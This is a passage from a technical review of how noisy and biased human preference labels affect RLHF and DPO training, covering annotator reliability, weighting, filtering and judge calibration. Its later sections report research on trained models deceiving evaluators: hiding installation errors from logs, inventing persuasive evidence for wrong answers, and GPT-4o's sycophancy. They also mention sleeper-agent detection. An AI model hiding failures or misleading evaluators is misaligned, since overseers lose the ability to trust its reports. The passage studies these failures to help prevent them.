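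Estimating reliability separately for each topic needs many more labels. If an annotator gets 80 out of 100 answers right, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%, and the weight of their vote from 0.9 to 2.0. If those 100 answers were spread evenly over ten topics, the estimate for each topic would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. A hierarchical version of Dawid–Skene, which Pullin and colleagues also describe, reduces such errors by pulling each annotator's estimates toward the group's average, more strongly when there are fewer labels. The same approach could work across topics, although it would underestimate a rare specialist's accuracy in their specialty.

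### Checking and paying annotators

A developer can test annotators' accuracy, instead of inferring it from agreement, by mixing in *gold questions*, which are items with known answers. The developer then doesn't have to trust the majority and, if the answers are factual, doesn't penalise anyone's taste. However, each topic needs its own set, and many preference questions have no known answer. Cai and Li add that gold questions don't suit chatbot users, who choose their own prompts.

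Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare two other checks. They assume that an annotator reports a real preference on some share t of comparisons and guesses on the rest. An expert could relabel some of the work, but an expert may simply have a different preference. If 70% of people, and 70% of experts, would choose A, the annotator agrees with the expert with probability

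½ + 2t(0.7 − ½)(0.7 − ½) = 0.5 + 0.08t.

A fully attentive annotator agrees 58.0% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons agrees 56.4% of the time. Telling the two apart, with a 10% chance of error either way, would take about 6,000 checks. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four real preference datasets, even an ideal test that uses the true preference probabilities would need 100 to 500 checks per annotator. They remark that a company able to afford that many expert checks could hire the experts to do the labelling.

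They propose asking the same annotator the same question twice. If attentive people repeat their answer 95% of the time, someone who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons will repeat theirs 86% of the time, and about 65 repeated questions are enough to tell the two apart. This check doesn't penalize people with unusual but stable values. But the 95% may be optimistic, because people in the memory study repeated their choices only 68% of the time after three days. If attentive annotators are no more consistent than that, the check needs about 1,100 repeated questions. It also can't catch an annotator who always picks the longer response, or who consults the same AI assistant both times.

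Liu and colleagues then ask how to pay people based on such checks. A company could offer a fixed bonus to anyone who passes a threshold, or pay in proportion to the share of checks passed. In both cases the company does worse than if it could observe quality directly. With n checks, this loss shrinks roughly as 1/√(n log n) for the fixed bonus and as 1/n for proportional pay, and no other contract improves on the 1/n rate. Quadrupling the number of checks therefore cuts the loss to a quarter under proportional pay, but only to a little under half with the bonus.

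In their model, annotators can raise their score only by paying more attention, but real annotators have other options. Someone whose pay depends on agreeing with an expert can try to guess what the expert would say, and someone whose pay depends on consistency can follow a simple rule, such as always choosing the response with more bullet points.

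## Weighting examples by confidence or agreement

Reliability scores require a record of who gave each label. If several people have compared the same two responses, a developer can also give the pair more weight the more they agreed. The weight can also come from annotators' ratings of how much better one response is, or from an AI judge's confidence. Unlike uniform smoothing, these methods adjust each pair separately, and they don't have to use information from the model being trained.

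### Four ways to use a vote

Suppose seven of ten people choose response A and three choose response B. Let s = 0.7 be the majority's share, and let d be the margin for A.

A *soft target* puts the share straight into the cross-entropy loss:

−s log σ(d) − (1 − s) log σ(−d).

This is the cDPO loss with ε set to 1 − s for this pair. It also equals the average loss over the ten votes treated as separate labels. The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.7, which means a margin of log(7/3), or about 0.85. If the form allows ties, each tie can count as half a vote for each side, as in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026). Six votes for A, two for B and two ties then give the same target of 0.7.

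A *loss weight* keeps the majority's choice as an ordinary label and multiplies its loss:

w · [−log σ(d)], with w = 2s − 1.

A unanimous vote has a weight of 1, an even split has 0, and the 7-to-3 vote has 0.4.

A *required margin*, or offset, m demands a larger score gap for a stronger preference:

−log σ(d − m).

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) uses this loss in its ODPO method, where the offset m grows with the difference between the two responses' quality scores. For votes, a natural choice of m is the log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), which is 0.85 here. An even split has an offset of zero and trains exactly as under plain DPO, so offsets increase the effect of clear labels without reducing the effect of doubtful ones.

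A *filter* trains on the majority's choice if s reaches a threshold t and drops the pair otherwise:

−log σ(d) if s ≥ t, and 0 if s < t.

With t at 0.8 the 7-to-3 vote disappears. With t at 0.6 it counts as much as a unanimous one.

The table shows how hard this one vote pushes the margin upward.

| Margin for A (d) | Soft target | Loss weight | Required margin | Filter, pair kept | Filter, pair dropped |
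|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2.2 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.29 | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0 |

The soft target and the loss weight produce equal gradients at the start of DPO, when every margin is zero. With the soft target and β at 0.1, DPO stops raising the odds of A against B once they have grown by a factor of about 4,800, and lowers them if they go higher. With the loss weight, DPO keeps raising the odds without limit, only more slowly than it would with a full label. Training with a required margin also has no stopping point, because it keeps widening the margin after the requirement is met.

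Only the soft target trains the model to expect that some people will choose B. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) recommends soft labels partly because they can preserve valid disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses vote shares as targets for a group of reward models instead of a single model.

### Geometric averaging

A soft target trains the model to split its preference in the same proportion as the votes, which can be a problem on close pairs. Suppose 11 of 20 people choose A, but the model has learned from thousands of other comparisons to give A a margin of 2.2. The soft target corresponds to a margin of only 0.20, so the loss pushes the margin down with a gradient of magnitude 0.35, even though an 11 to 9 vote is weak evidence.

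*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a loss, GDPO, that makes little use of such pairs. It replaces the probability of the chosen response with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, π(A)^s · π(B)^(1−s), and gives the rejected response the opposite weights. Taking the logarithm of the ratio gives

[s log π(A) + (1 − s) log π(B)] − [(1 − s) log π(A) + s log π(B)] = (2s − 1)[log π(A) − log π(B)].

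The same happens to the reference model's probabilities, so the whole margin shrinks by the factor 2s − 1 and the loss becomes

−log σ((2s − 1)d).

The derivation ignores the constants needed to make the averages proper probabilities. The push on the margin is (2s − 1) · σ(−(2s − 1)d). For the vote of 11 to 9, this is an upward push of 0.04 at a margin of 2.2. An even split has no effect, whereas a soft target of one half would pull the margin to zero.

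Which behaviour is better depends on what the split means. If the two responses are about equally good, or the voters were guessing, there is little to learn from the pair, and it makes sense to leave the margin alone, as GDPO does. If people really are evenly divided, the soft target teaches the model that fact and GDPO does not. GDPO also has no finite target for the margin when the vote is uneven. On a 7-to-3 vote, its push at a margin of 5 is still 0.05, compared with 0.007 for plain DPO, so enough training on that pair alone could raise the margin higher than plain DPO would.

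The paper tested GDPO on Plasma Plan, a set of step-by-step plans for everyday goals such as seeing a film. The model being trained was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, supplied the soft labels, wrote the plans the trained model had to beat, and judged the results. The table shows the share of comparisons the trained model won as the researchers flipped more labels.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
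|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with ordinary labels | 83.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| cDPO with soft labels | 76.0 | 73.4 | 71.7 | 70.6 |
| GDPO | 85.5 | 84.3 | 82.8 | 81.1 |

GDPO scored highest throughout, but flipping labels lowered its score by 4.4 points and DPO's by only 3.6, so its lead over DPO narrowed to 1.5 points. With one training run per setting and 861 test prompts, that gap is about the size of the sampling error in either score. The test is therefore poor evidence that GDPO resists flipped labels better than DPO.

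Soft-label cDPO trailed even without any flips, so its low scores need another explanation. It was the best of the three at predicting which response the judge would prefer, averaged over three kinds of test pair. The paper attributes the low scores to a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing text, since a model can estimate every preference correctly and still have a mediocre response as its most likely output. The finite targets fit this explanation because they stop the language model from moving far from its starting point. A lower β would have let the model move further, but cDPO used DPO's value of 0.1, while GDPO used 0.3 to make up for its smaller updates. Soft targets may suit a separate reward model better than they suit DPO, because a reward model is meant to estimate preferences.

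### Strong and slight preferences

Annotators can also report how much better the chosen response is. Amini and colleagues used such scores to set the offsets in ODPO. In one test, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and compared how positive each method made the reviews for a given drift from the reference model. ODPO produced between 66% and 100% of the best trade-offs, depending on the size of the dataset. But a sentiment classifier supplied both the quality scores and the final evaluation, so the offsets contained no errors by the test's own standard. Amini and colleagues also tested ODPO on summaries, using human quality scores, and on average it beat human-written summaries more often than DPO did.

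In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared using human ratings as offsets in the loss with using them as weights on it. The ratings were 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter reward models and scored them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons that each have one accepted answer. The models scored 91.5 with either the ordinary loss or the offset, and 92.7 when the loss was multiplied by the rating.

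The two losses differ most on pairs the model gets badly wrong. If it favours the rejected response by a margin of 3, an offset of 1 gives a push of 0.98 and an offset of 3 gives 0.998, so the strength of the preference hardly matters. A weight of 3 makes the push three times as large as a weight of 1. Wang and colleagues argue that weighting also reduces the harm from annotation errors, since people should make fewer mistakes when one response is much better. They did not measure this, but people in the memory study repeated their strong choices more often than their slight ones.

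The gain did not carry over to DPO. On Arena-Hard, weighted DPO scored 52.9, ordinary DPO 52.8 and DPO with offsets 52.6, with error bars of nearly three points either way.

### Dropping doubtful pairs

HelpSteer2-Preference also relies heavily on filtering. Three to five people rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues then processed the ratings as follows:

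1. Keep the three ratings that are closest together.
2. Drop the pair if those three still span more than two points, which removed 10% of the pairs.
3. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Drop the pair if the result is zero, which removed 22%.

This left 7,118 pairs. A standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. The rise is little evidence of greater accuracy, because removing dissenting ratings raises agreement whether or not the dissenters were wrong. Suppose five people rate a pair −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The three closest ratings are 1, 2 and 2, and their average of 1.67 rounds to 2. The dataset then lists the second response as better and omits the ratings of the two people who clearly preferred the first.

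Filtering improved the reward model's score on RewardBench. The best version before a final adjustment scored 93.7. Putting back the pairs with widely spread ratings lowered this to 92.7, and using all the ratings instead of the closest three lowered it to 92.3. Wang and colleagues did not test the effect of the largest cut, which removed pairs whose ratings average to zero. They also used RewardBench scores to choose which checkpoint to report, so differences of a point or less might not appear on another benchmark.

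*Skywork-Reward-V2*, by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), applied filtering on a much larger scale, keeping 26 million of 40 million preference pairs. In the first stage, people verified a small set of labels under a strict protocol. Language models labelled many more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples, and each new round concentrated on the kinds of pair that the current reward model got wrong. In the second stage, which involved no people, reward models trained in the first stage checked the remaining labels, and language models reviewed those that contradicted the best reward model. Later tests of RW-DPO and PLC-DPO used reward models from this series as judges.

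In tests on one round of the first stage, curation by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. A separate test varied the resources available to the human annotators.

| What annotators could use | Gain over the starting reward model (71.0) |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | +0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | +1.1 |
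| Also search engines, AI assistants and other tools | +3.2 |

Most of the benefit therefore came from better-informed judgments. People who saw only what an ordinary annotator sees added little.

Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model. Reversing the labels of discarded pairs and putting them back raised the largest model's average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6. Judged by the benchmarks, then, many of the discarded labels were backwards, not merely uncertain.

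### Whether agreement tracks correctness

All these methods assume that a label with more agreement or confidence is more likely to be right. A confidence score is *calibrated* if labels with a score of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time, and likewise for every other score. Vote shares and stated confidence can both be poorly calibrated.

Small votes are an unreliable measure of agreement. If people are evenly split on a pair, three independent voters will still be unanimous a quarter of the time, and a 7-to-3 vote is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 40% to 89%. When the vote share is used as a soft target, these errors average out over many similar comparisons, because the share is right on average. They don't average out under weighting or filtering, which favour votes that came out lopsided by chance.

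The table shows this calculation for a model that pools many similar comparisons, each with three votes. In the last column, a popular misconception means that only 34% of people choose the better response.

| Use of the three votes | Learned preference for A when 70% choose A | Learned preference for the better response when 34% choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Soft target | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Majority label | 0.78 | 0.27 |
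| Majority label, weighted by 2s − 1 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Unanimous votes only | 0.93 | 0.12 |

Like the corrections for random flips, the stricter methods help if the 30% chose B by accident. If those people prefer B, the methods make the majority look larger than it is. They also strengthen the misconception.

Confidence from an AI judge has other faults. A developer can get it by asking the judge the same question repeatedly, by asking for a number, or by reading the probabilities of its possible answers, as *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) describes. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges' confidence substantially overstates how often they are correct. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), which had models compare search results, one judge's average confidence was 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong. The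 formula 2s − 1 turns those into weights of 0.96 and 0.93, which would barely distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones.

Preference training may contribute to this. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model's confidence calibration was good after supervised training, but DPO and reinforcement learning worsened it.

Swapping the order of the two options is an easy way to expose some of the overconfidence. When the search-result judges contradicted themselves after a swap, their confidence was above 0.95 in both orders about 75% of the time. Averaging the probability a judge gives one option across both orders turns such a contradiction into a score near one half. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, found that this average gives better-calibrated confidence than standard measures. They had the judge abstain when this confidence fell below a threshold, and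 with a target error rate of 10%, just under 10% of the accepted judgments were wrong. The guarantee on the error rate holds only if new comparisons resemble those used to set the threshold.

Swapping the order of the answers can't reveal an error that the judge makes in both orders, such as a preference for longer answers. The GDPO experiments averaged over both orders, and PaLM 2-L still disagreed with human judges on 19% of the plans they compared. Because the same model produced the training labels and the final verdicts, the win rates would not show any harm from those disagreements.

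The best evidence for trusting a model's confidence comes from Afzali, Jeon and Brbić's *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). They trained a small model on 30% of the human labels in a dataset and had it label the rest. They then trained a larger model on those new labels, weighting each example by 2s − 1, where s is the small model's confidence in its choice. In an earlier test on HH-RLHF, training on only the 30% of model labels with the highest confidence beat training on all the human labels for the same pairs.

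The small model learned from human labels, so it's a little odd that its labels are better. This may be because it reproduces the general pattern of those labels without the individual slips. The larger models trained for five passes, so they had plenty of opportunity to memorise slips in the human data. But labels that follow the general pattern also omit unusual preferences and repeat common mistakes. The evaluation would probably not reveal this, because another reward model scored the results. Afzali and colleagues call their weight well calibrated, but they show only that it lies between 0 and 1.

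### What a filter leaves out

In three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined for their study of annotator pay, most comparisons were close calls, so a strict filter would discard most of the data. It would also remove more data on some topics than on others. Among the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues sampled from MultiPref, 16% involved safety and 20% involved two different ways of refusing a request. In one example, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response lists some, and the other says that physical discipline is not acceptable. In another, a user asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one response is a refusal while the other is an enthusiastic answer.

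A model trained without pairs that annotators disagree on still has to answer prompts like those, and it will extrapolate from clearer cases. Reward models already tend to favour one response strongly even when people have no clear preference. An earlier Skywork model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.84 on pairs where annotators agreed, and 0.76 on pairs that most of them called a tie. When Zhang and colleagues trained their own model on every MultiPref label instead of the majority's choice, the average probability for ties fell from 0.66 to 0.58, but the model's confidence on the clear pairs fell too.

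A compromise is to give doubtful pairs less weight, but never zero. *TUR-DPO* (2026) does this by setting a minimum weight, noting that hard pairs are more likely both to get low weights and to be mislabelled. But weighting can't determine whether the model should discuss disciplining a pet. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers often want a consistent policy for contested requests, such as refusing whenever some users think the model should, or asking what the user meant. A developer with such a policy can have annotators use it to relabel the contested pairs, much as Skywork's annotators worked from written guidelines.

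## Mistakes that most annotators share

Suppose 70% of people prefer a fluent wrong answer to a plain correct one. The correct answer then has an observed preference probability q of 0.30, although everyone would choose it if no one made mistakes. The table shows what a model learns from many such comparisons, using ε = 0.2 for methods that need it.

| Method | Learned preference for the correct answer | Rise in the odds of the wrong answer under DPO (β = 0.1) |
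|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 0.38 | 130 times |
| Plain training | 0.30 | 4,800 times |
| rDPO or forward correction | 0.17 | 9.8 million times |
| Majority label from nine annotators | 0.10 | 4 billion times |
| The loss σ(−d) | 0 | no limit |

When most annotators make the same mistake, label smoothing does the least harm, and the methods that work best against random label flips do the most. If nine people judge independently and each has a 70% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 90% of the time. With 25 people, it is wrong 98% of the time. Adding people helps only when each person is more likely to be right than wrong.

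The noise equation can handle this case if the developer gives it the right error rate. With ε = 0.7, it gives p = (0.3 − 0.7)/(1 − 1.4) = 1. But the developer can't tell from the labels alone that 0.7 is right, and so must already know that most people get this kind of question wrong.

Methods that flag suspicious labels don't reveal mistakes that most annotators share, because a model that has learned such a mistake flags the correct labels. Pessimistic distillation also fails if every reward model in its set has learned the same mistake.

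Annotators can make the same mistake because they hold the same false belief or because they work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared annotation conditions affect annotators' state when they judge, so their biases may be correlated. Checks for disagreement between annotators would then miss these shared biases.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

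Careful people can also make the same mistake because they all have the same incomplete information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses training in this situation. The AI system sees everything that happens, while the evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to choose the run with the higher expected value under that belief. Ordinary training assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so the score it learns reflects how good a run looks to the evaluator.

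In the paper's main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics card. If the CUDA installation fails, an error appears in the log unless the agent has added a command that discards error messages. A log with no mention of CUDA could therefore mean that the agent never tried to install it, or that it tried, failed and hid the error.

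Suppose the evaluator values a failed installation at −1 and a skipped one at 0, and thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log hides a failure. They then value the silent log at −0.1 and a visible error at −1, so they label the agent that hid its failure as the better one. Other evaluators with the same log and beliefs would tend to choose the same way, because the choice doesn't come from a misclick or a misreading.

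Making the evaluator more suspicious fixes this example but causes trouble in another, where the agent installs NumPy, a Python library. By default, the installer logs nothing when it succeeds. If the evaluator suspects that an empty log means the agent skipped the installation, training favours a verbose setting that fills the log with details the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator is too trusting, training favours skipping the installation.

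Lang and colleagues call the two failures *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*. To define them, they measure how far each run looks better than it is (its overestimation error) and how far it looks worse than it is (its underestimation error). Compared with the best possible behaviour, a trained system shows

- deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher and it looks better overall
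- overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower and it is actually worse.

Their everyday example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting detailing last week's work. The adviser ends up better informed, but the student and adviser have no time left to plan the next steps.

The main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that evaluators choose according to Bradley–Terry given their beliefs, and that training has unlimited comparisons. If the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best, a system trained this way must show at least one of the two failures. The proof starts from the fact that, on average,

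(how good it looks) − (how good it is) = overestimation − underestimation.

The trained system looks better than the best behaviour but is worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger. Annotators must therefore either overestimate the trained system more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification. The same reasoning applies to DPO.

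The theorem describes the form a failure must take, but not how often failures occur. Real evaluators are less consistent than those in the model, and Lang and colleagues expect this to make things at least as bad.

#### Modelling what the evaluator believed

Lang and colleagues propose including the evaluator's beliefs in the training calculation. If the developer knows how likely the evaluator considers each course of events after seeing each log, training can search for values that would explain the evaluator's choices given those beliefs. In four small tests with simulated evaluators, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while the belief-aware version found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the choices would not be enough to identify the best behaviour.

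In the fourth test, the agent still hid its errors. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so even if we know the evaluator's beliefs perfectly, we can't tell from their choices how much they object to the agent switching them off.

When the choices contain enough information, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But someone still has to specify those beliefs, which differ from person to person and don't cover every detail of a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features they care about. They also mention combining a few expensive judgments based on full information with many cheap ones, and letting evaluators question the model about what it did.

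### What choices can reveal about values

It would be convenient if a system could work out people's errors and their values together, given enough observations of what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The argument has four steps:

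1. Behaviour depends on the reward and the planner together, and an observer sees only behaviour. The observer may even know exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help.
2. Any reward fits the behaviour if the planner is strange enough. So whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, some reward that fits would make its regret at least half of the worst possible.
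3. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are very simple. The person might want nothing and just happen to act this way. They might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do, or they might want the opposite and always pick the worst option.
4. A sensible explanation is more complicated, because it has to describe each bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to cover why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

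The third step depends on how simplicity is measured. Armstrong and Mindermann use the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, but someone could invent a programming language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They accept this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, though their definition of that term still relies on a judgment of what is reasonable. The fourth step is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that judgments of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person.

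Part of the argument holds even if the fourth step is wrong. If we take any sensible explanation and reverse both everything the person wants and the planner, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is almost as simple. RW-DPO's reliability weights have the same symmetry.

People infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by arguing that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Asking people what they want doesn't remove the need for assumptions, because their answers are also behaviour. Taking those answers at face value assumes that people know their wishes and report them accurately.

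These answers are convincing, but the practical implications are fairly limited. No developer would seriously consider the absurd explanations, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will suffice.

Preference training uses the Bradley–Terry model, which treats people's errors as random. If everyone overrates confident answers, the model can fit the labels only by treating confidence as something people value.

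Ghafouri and colleagues give framing as an example. People choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate", though the facts are the same. A random-choice model would treat the variation as a weak preference. A better model of choice could include such effects, but its designer would have to decide which effects are errors.

### Models that became more convincing

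In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on flawed approval makes models better at winning it without making them more accurate. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters, small by today's standards. One picked an answer to a question about a long story and argued for it, and people had three minutes to judge whether the answer was right. The other wrote programs, which people had up to ten minutes to test.

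For the story task, the researchers trained against two reward models, each learned from human judgments. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
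| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed in any of the three settings. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more errors on the trained model's outputs. The trained story model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was harder to check by reading. When the researchers used true correctness as the reward instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

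*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports a serious problem in the story experiment's code. The reward models never received the story, and the model being trained received only its first few hundred words. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. Because the reward model could not recognise a correct answer and the trained model usually could not find one, sounding right was the main way left to earn reward.

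Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. With the new model but the old restrictions, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy, but not all of the original pattern.

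The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model's limited view was intentional, because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full story either. They respond that those judges had other sources of information. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, and they tested only one of the three settings. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

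The original figures are therefore poor evidence about how much ordinary training misleads people. They are better evidence for the mechanism Lang and colleagues describe, since training favoured persuasion when the source of the reward lacked access to the relevant facts, and accuracy when it had access.

### Sycophancy and user ratings

A deployed product provided a clearer case in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses favoured pleasing users over good judgment. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

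OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI published no experiment isolating the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

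The tests before release did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but a trial that measures whether users like a model can't reveal that training has made it too eager to please. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It also had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage.

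An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should help with flattery that users come to regret, but it would do less about false beliefs they never discover.

#### How training amplifies a bias

A modest preference for agreement can have a large effect on the trained model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the size of the effect. As in the derivation of DPO, the best model for a reward r multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Agreement with users' false beliefs increases if this factor is higher, on average, for responses that agree than for those that correct the user.

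For example, a model might initially agree with a particular false belief 10% of the time. If 70% of annotators prefer the agreeing response, its reward is higher by log(7/3), or 0.85. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 4,800, and the model ends up agreeing 99.8% of the time.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. If a model agrees with a false belief in 10% of its responses, and the reward model scores all of those above every correction, choosing from 16 responses raises the rate of agreement to 81%. If the model never agrees with the false belief, choosing among its responses can't raise the rate, however biased the reward model is.

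Shapira and colleagues tested several models, datasets and ways of introducing bias, and found that rewards often favoured agreement. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing responses, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. In the example, the penalty is 0.85 and the model still agrees 10% of the time. The developer needs a way to detect agreement, and to penalise only agreement with false beliefs, must also know which of the users' beliefs are false.

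### Evidence from outside the labels

Such knowledge has to come from somewhere other than ordinary annotators. The main candidates are experts, better-informed evaluators, outcomes that a computer can check, and what the model learned before humans labelled its answers. Each replaces the assumption that most annotators are right with another assumption.

#### Expert-checked samples

A few expert checks can expose a shared error if they cover the topic where it occurs. Suppose 70% of the labels on one topic are wrong and an expert checks 20 of them. There is about a 95% chance that the expert will disagree with more than half of those 20, whereas collecting another thousand ordinary labels would only confirm the mistake. The developer can then have experts relabel the topic or write instructions that warn annotators about the error.

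Finding the topic where most annotators make the same mistake is the hard part. If it makes up 1% of the dataset, a random sample of 500 comparisons will contain about five examples of it, with three or four wrong labels among them. If a fifth of the other labels are wrong, an expert checking the sample will find about 99 more errors, and nothing will make those three or four stand out. Getting 20 examples by random sampling would take about 2,000 checks. Sampling separately from each topic takes far fewer, but the developer has to divide the data in a way that groups the affected comparisons together.

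This method assumes the experts know the answer and don't share the annotators' mistake. It also works better for questions of fact than for questions of taste. Someone must also be willing to act on the result. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, but their impressions were vague and conflicted with the user data.

#### Better-informed evaluators

Ordinary people can often do an expert's job if they have enough time and information. The best evidence for this in preference training comes from the curation of Skywork's data, where annotators with search engines and other tools helped far more than those without. Wen and colleagues' story questions also suggest this. People with three minutes misjudged over 40% of the model's answers even before reinforcement learning, while the answer key came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

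Giving evaluators more help works only if their errors come from a lack of time or information. It won't change the labels of people who know a response flatters them and like it anyway. The help must also come from a source that doesn't share the evaluators' errors, which rules out an AI assistant with the same misconceptions.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect incorrect programs from the model's internal activations. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a *sleeper agent*, a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a certain trigger. Their method did little better than guessing on programs from their own training. A detector that works on deliberate sabotage may therefore miss errors that arise from ordinary training.

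#### Checkable outcomes

Some answers can be checked without a human judge. A proof checker can verify a proof, and a program either passes a test or fails it. In the programming experiment, rewarding the model for code that passed all the tests (34 per problem on average) made it more accurate, while rewarding it for code that passed the two easiest tests made it more misleading.

In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the human evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The original model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests.

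Replacing human judgments with tests assumes that the tests cover everything that matters. Tests are usually the best option where they exist, because a developer can inspect and improve them more easily than a crowd's judgment. But no test can settle whether a reply to a grieving user was kind or whether career advice was wise. Even for code, a developer can't tell much from tests of the output about whether anyone will be able to maintain the program.

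#### Answers from the model itself

The most radical option is to do without human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start from the idea that a pretrained model, one that has learned only from large amounts of text, already has concepts such as truth and helpfulness. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that make sense together. It gives any set of labels the score

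α · (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the model can easily predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all follow one idea. The second rules out contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as true. Without it, the search sometimes gives every example the same label. The search runs as follows:

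1. Label a few examples at random, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. Repair any contradictions this creates, changing earlier labels if necessary.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, keep it only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

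The table gives test accuracy after fine-tuning on different labels.

| Task | Trusted labels | Ordinary human labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 78.1 | – | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 92.0 | – | 90.9 |
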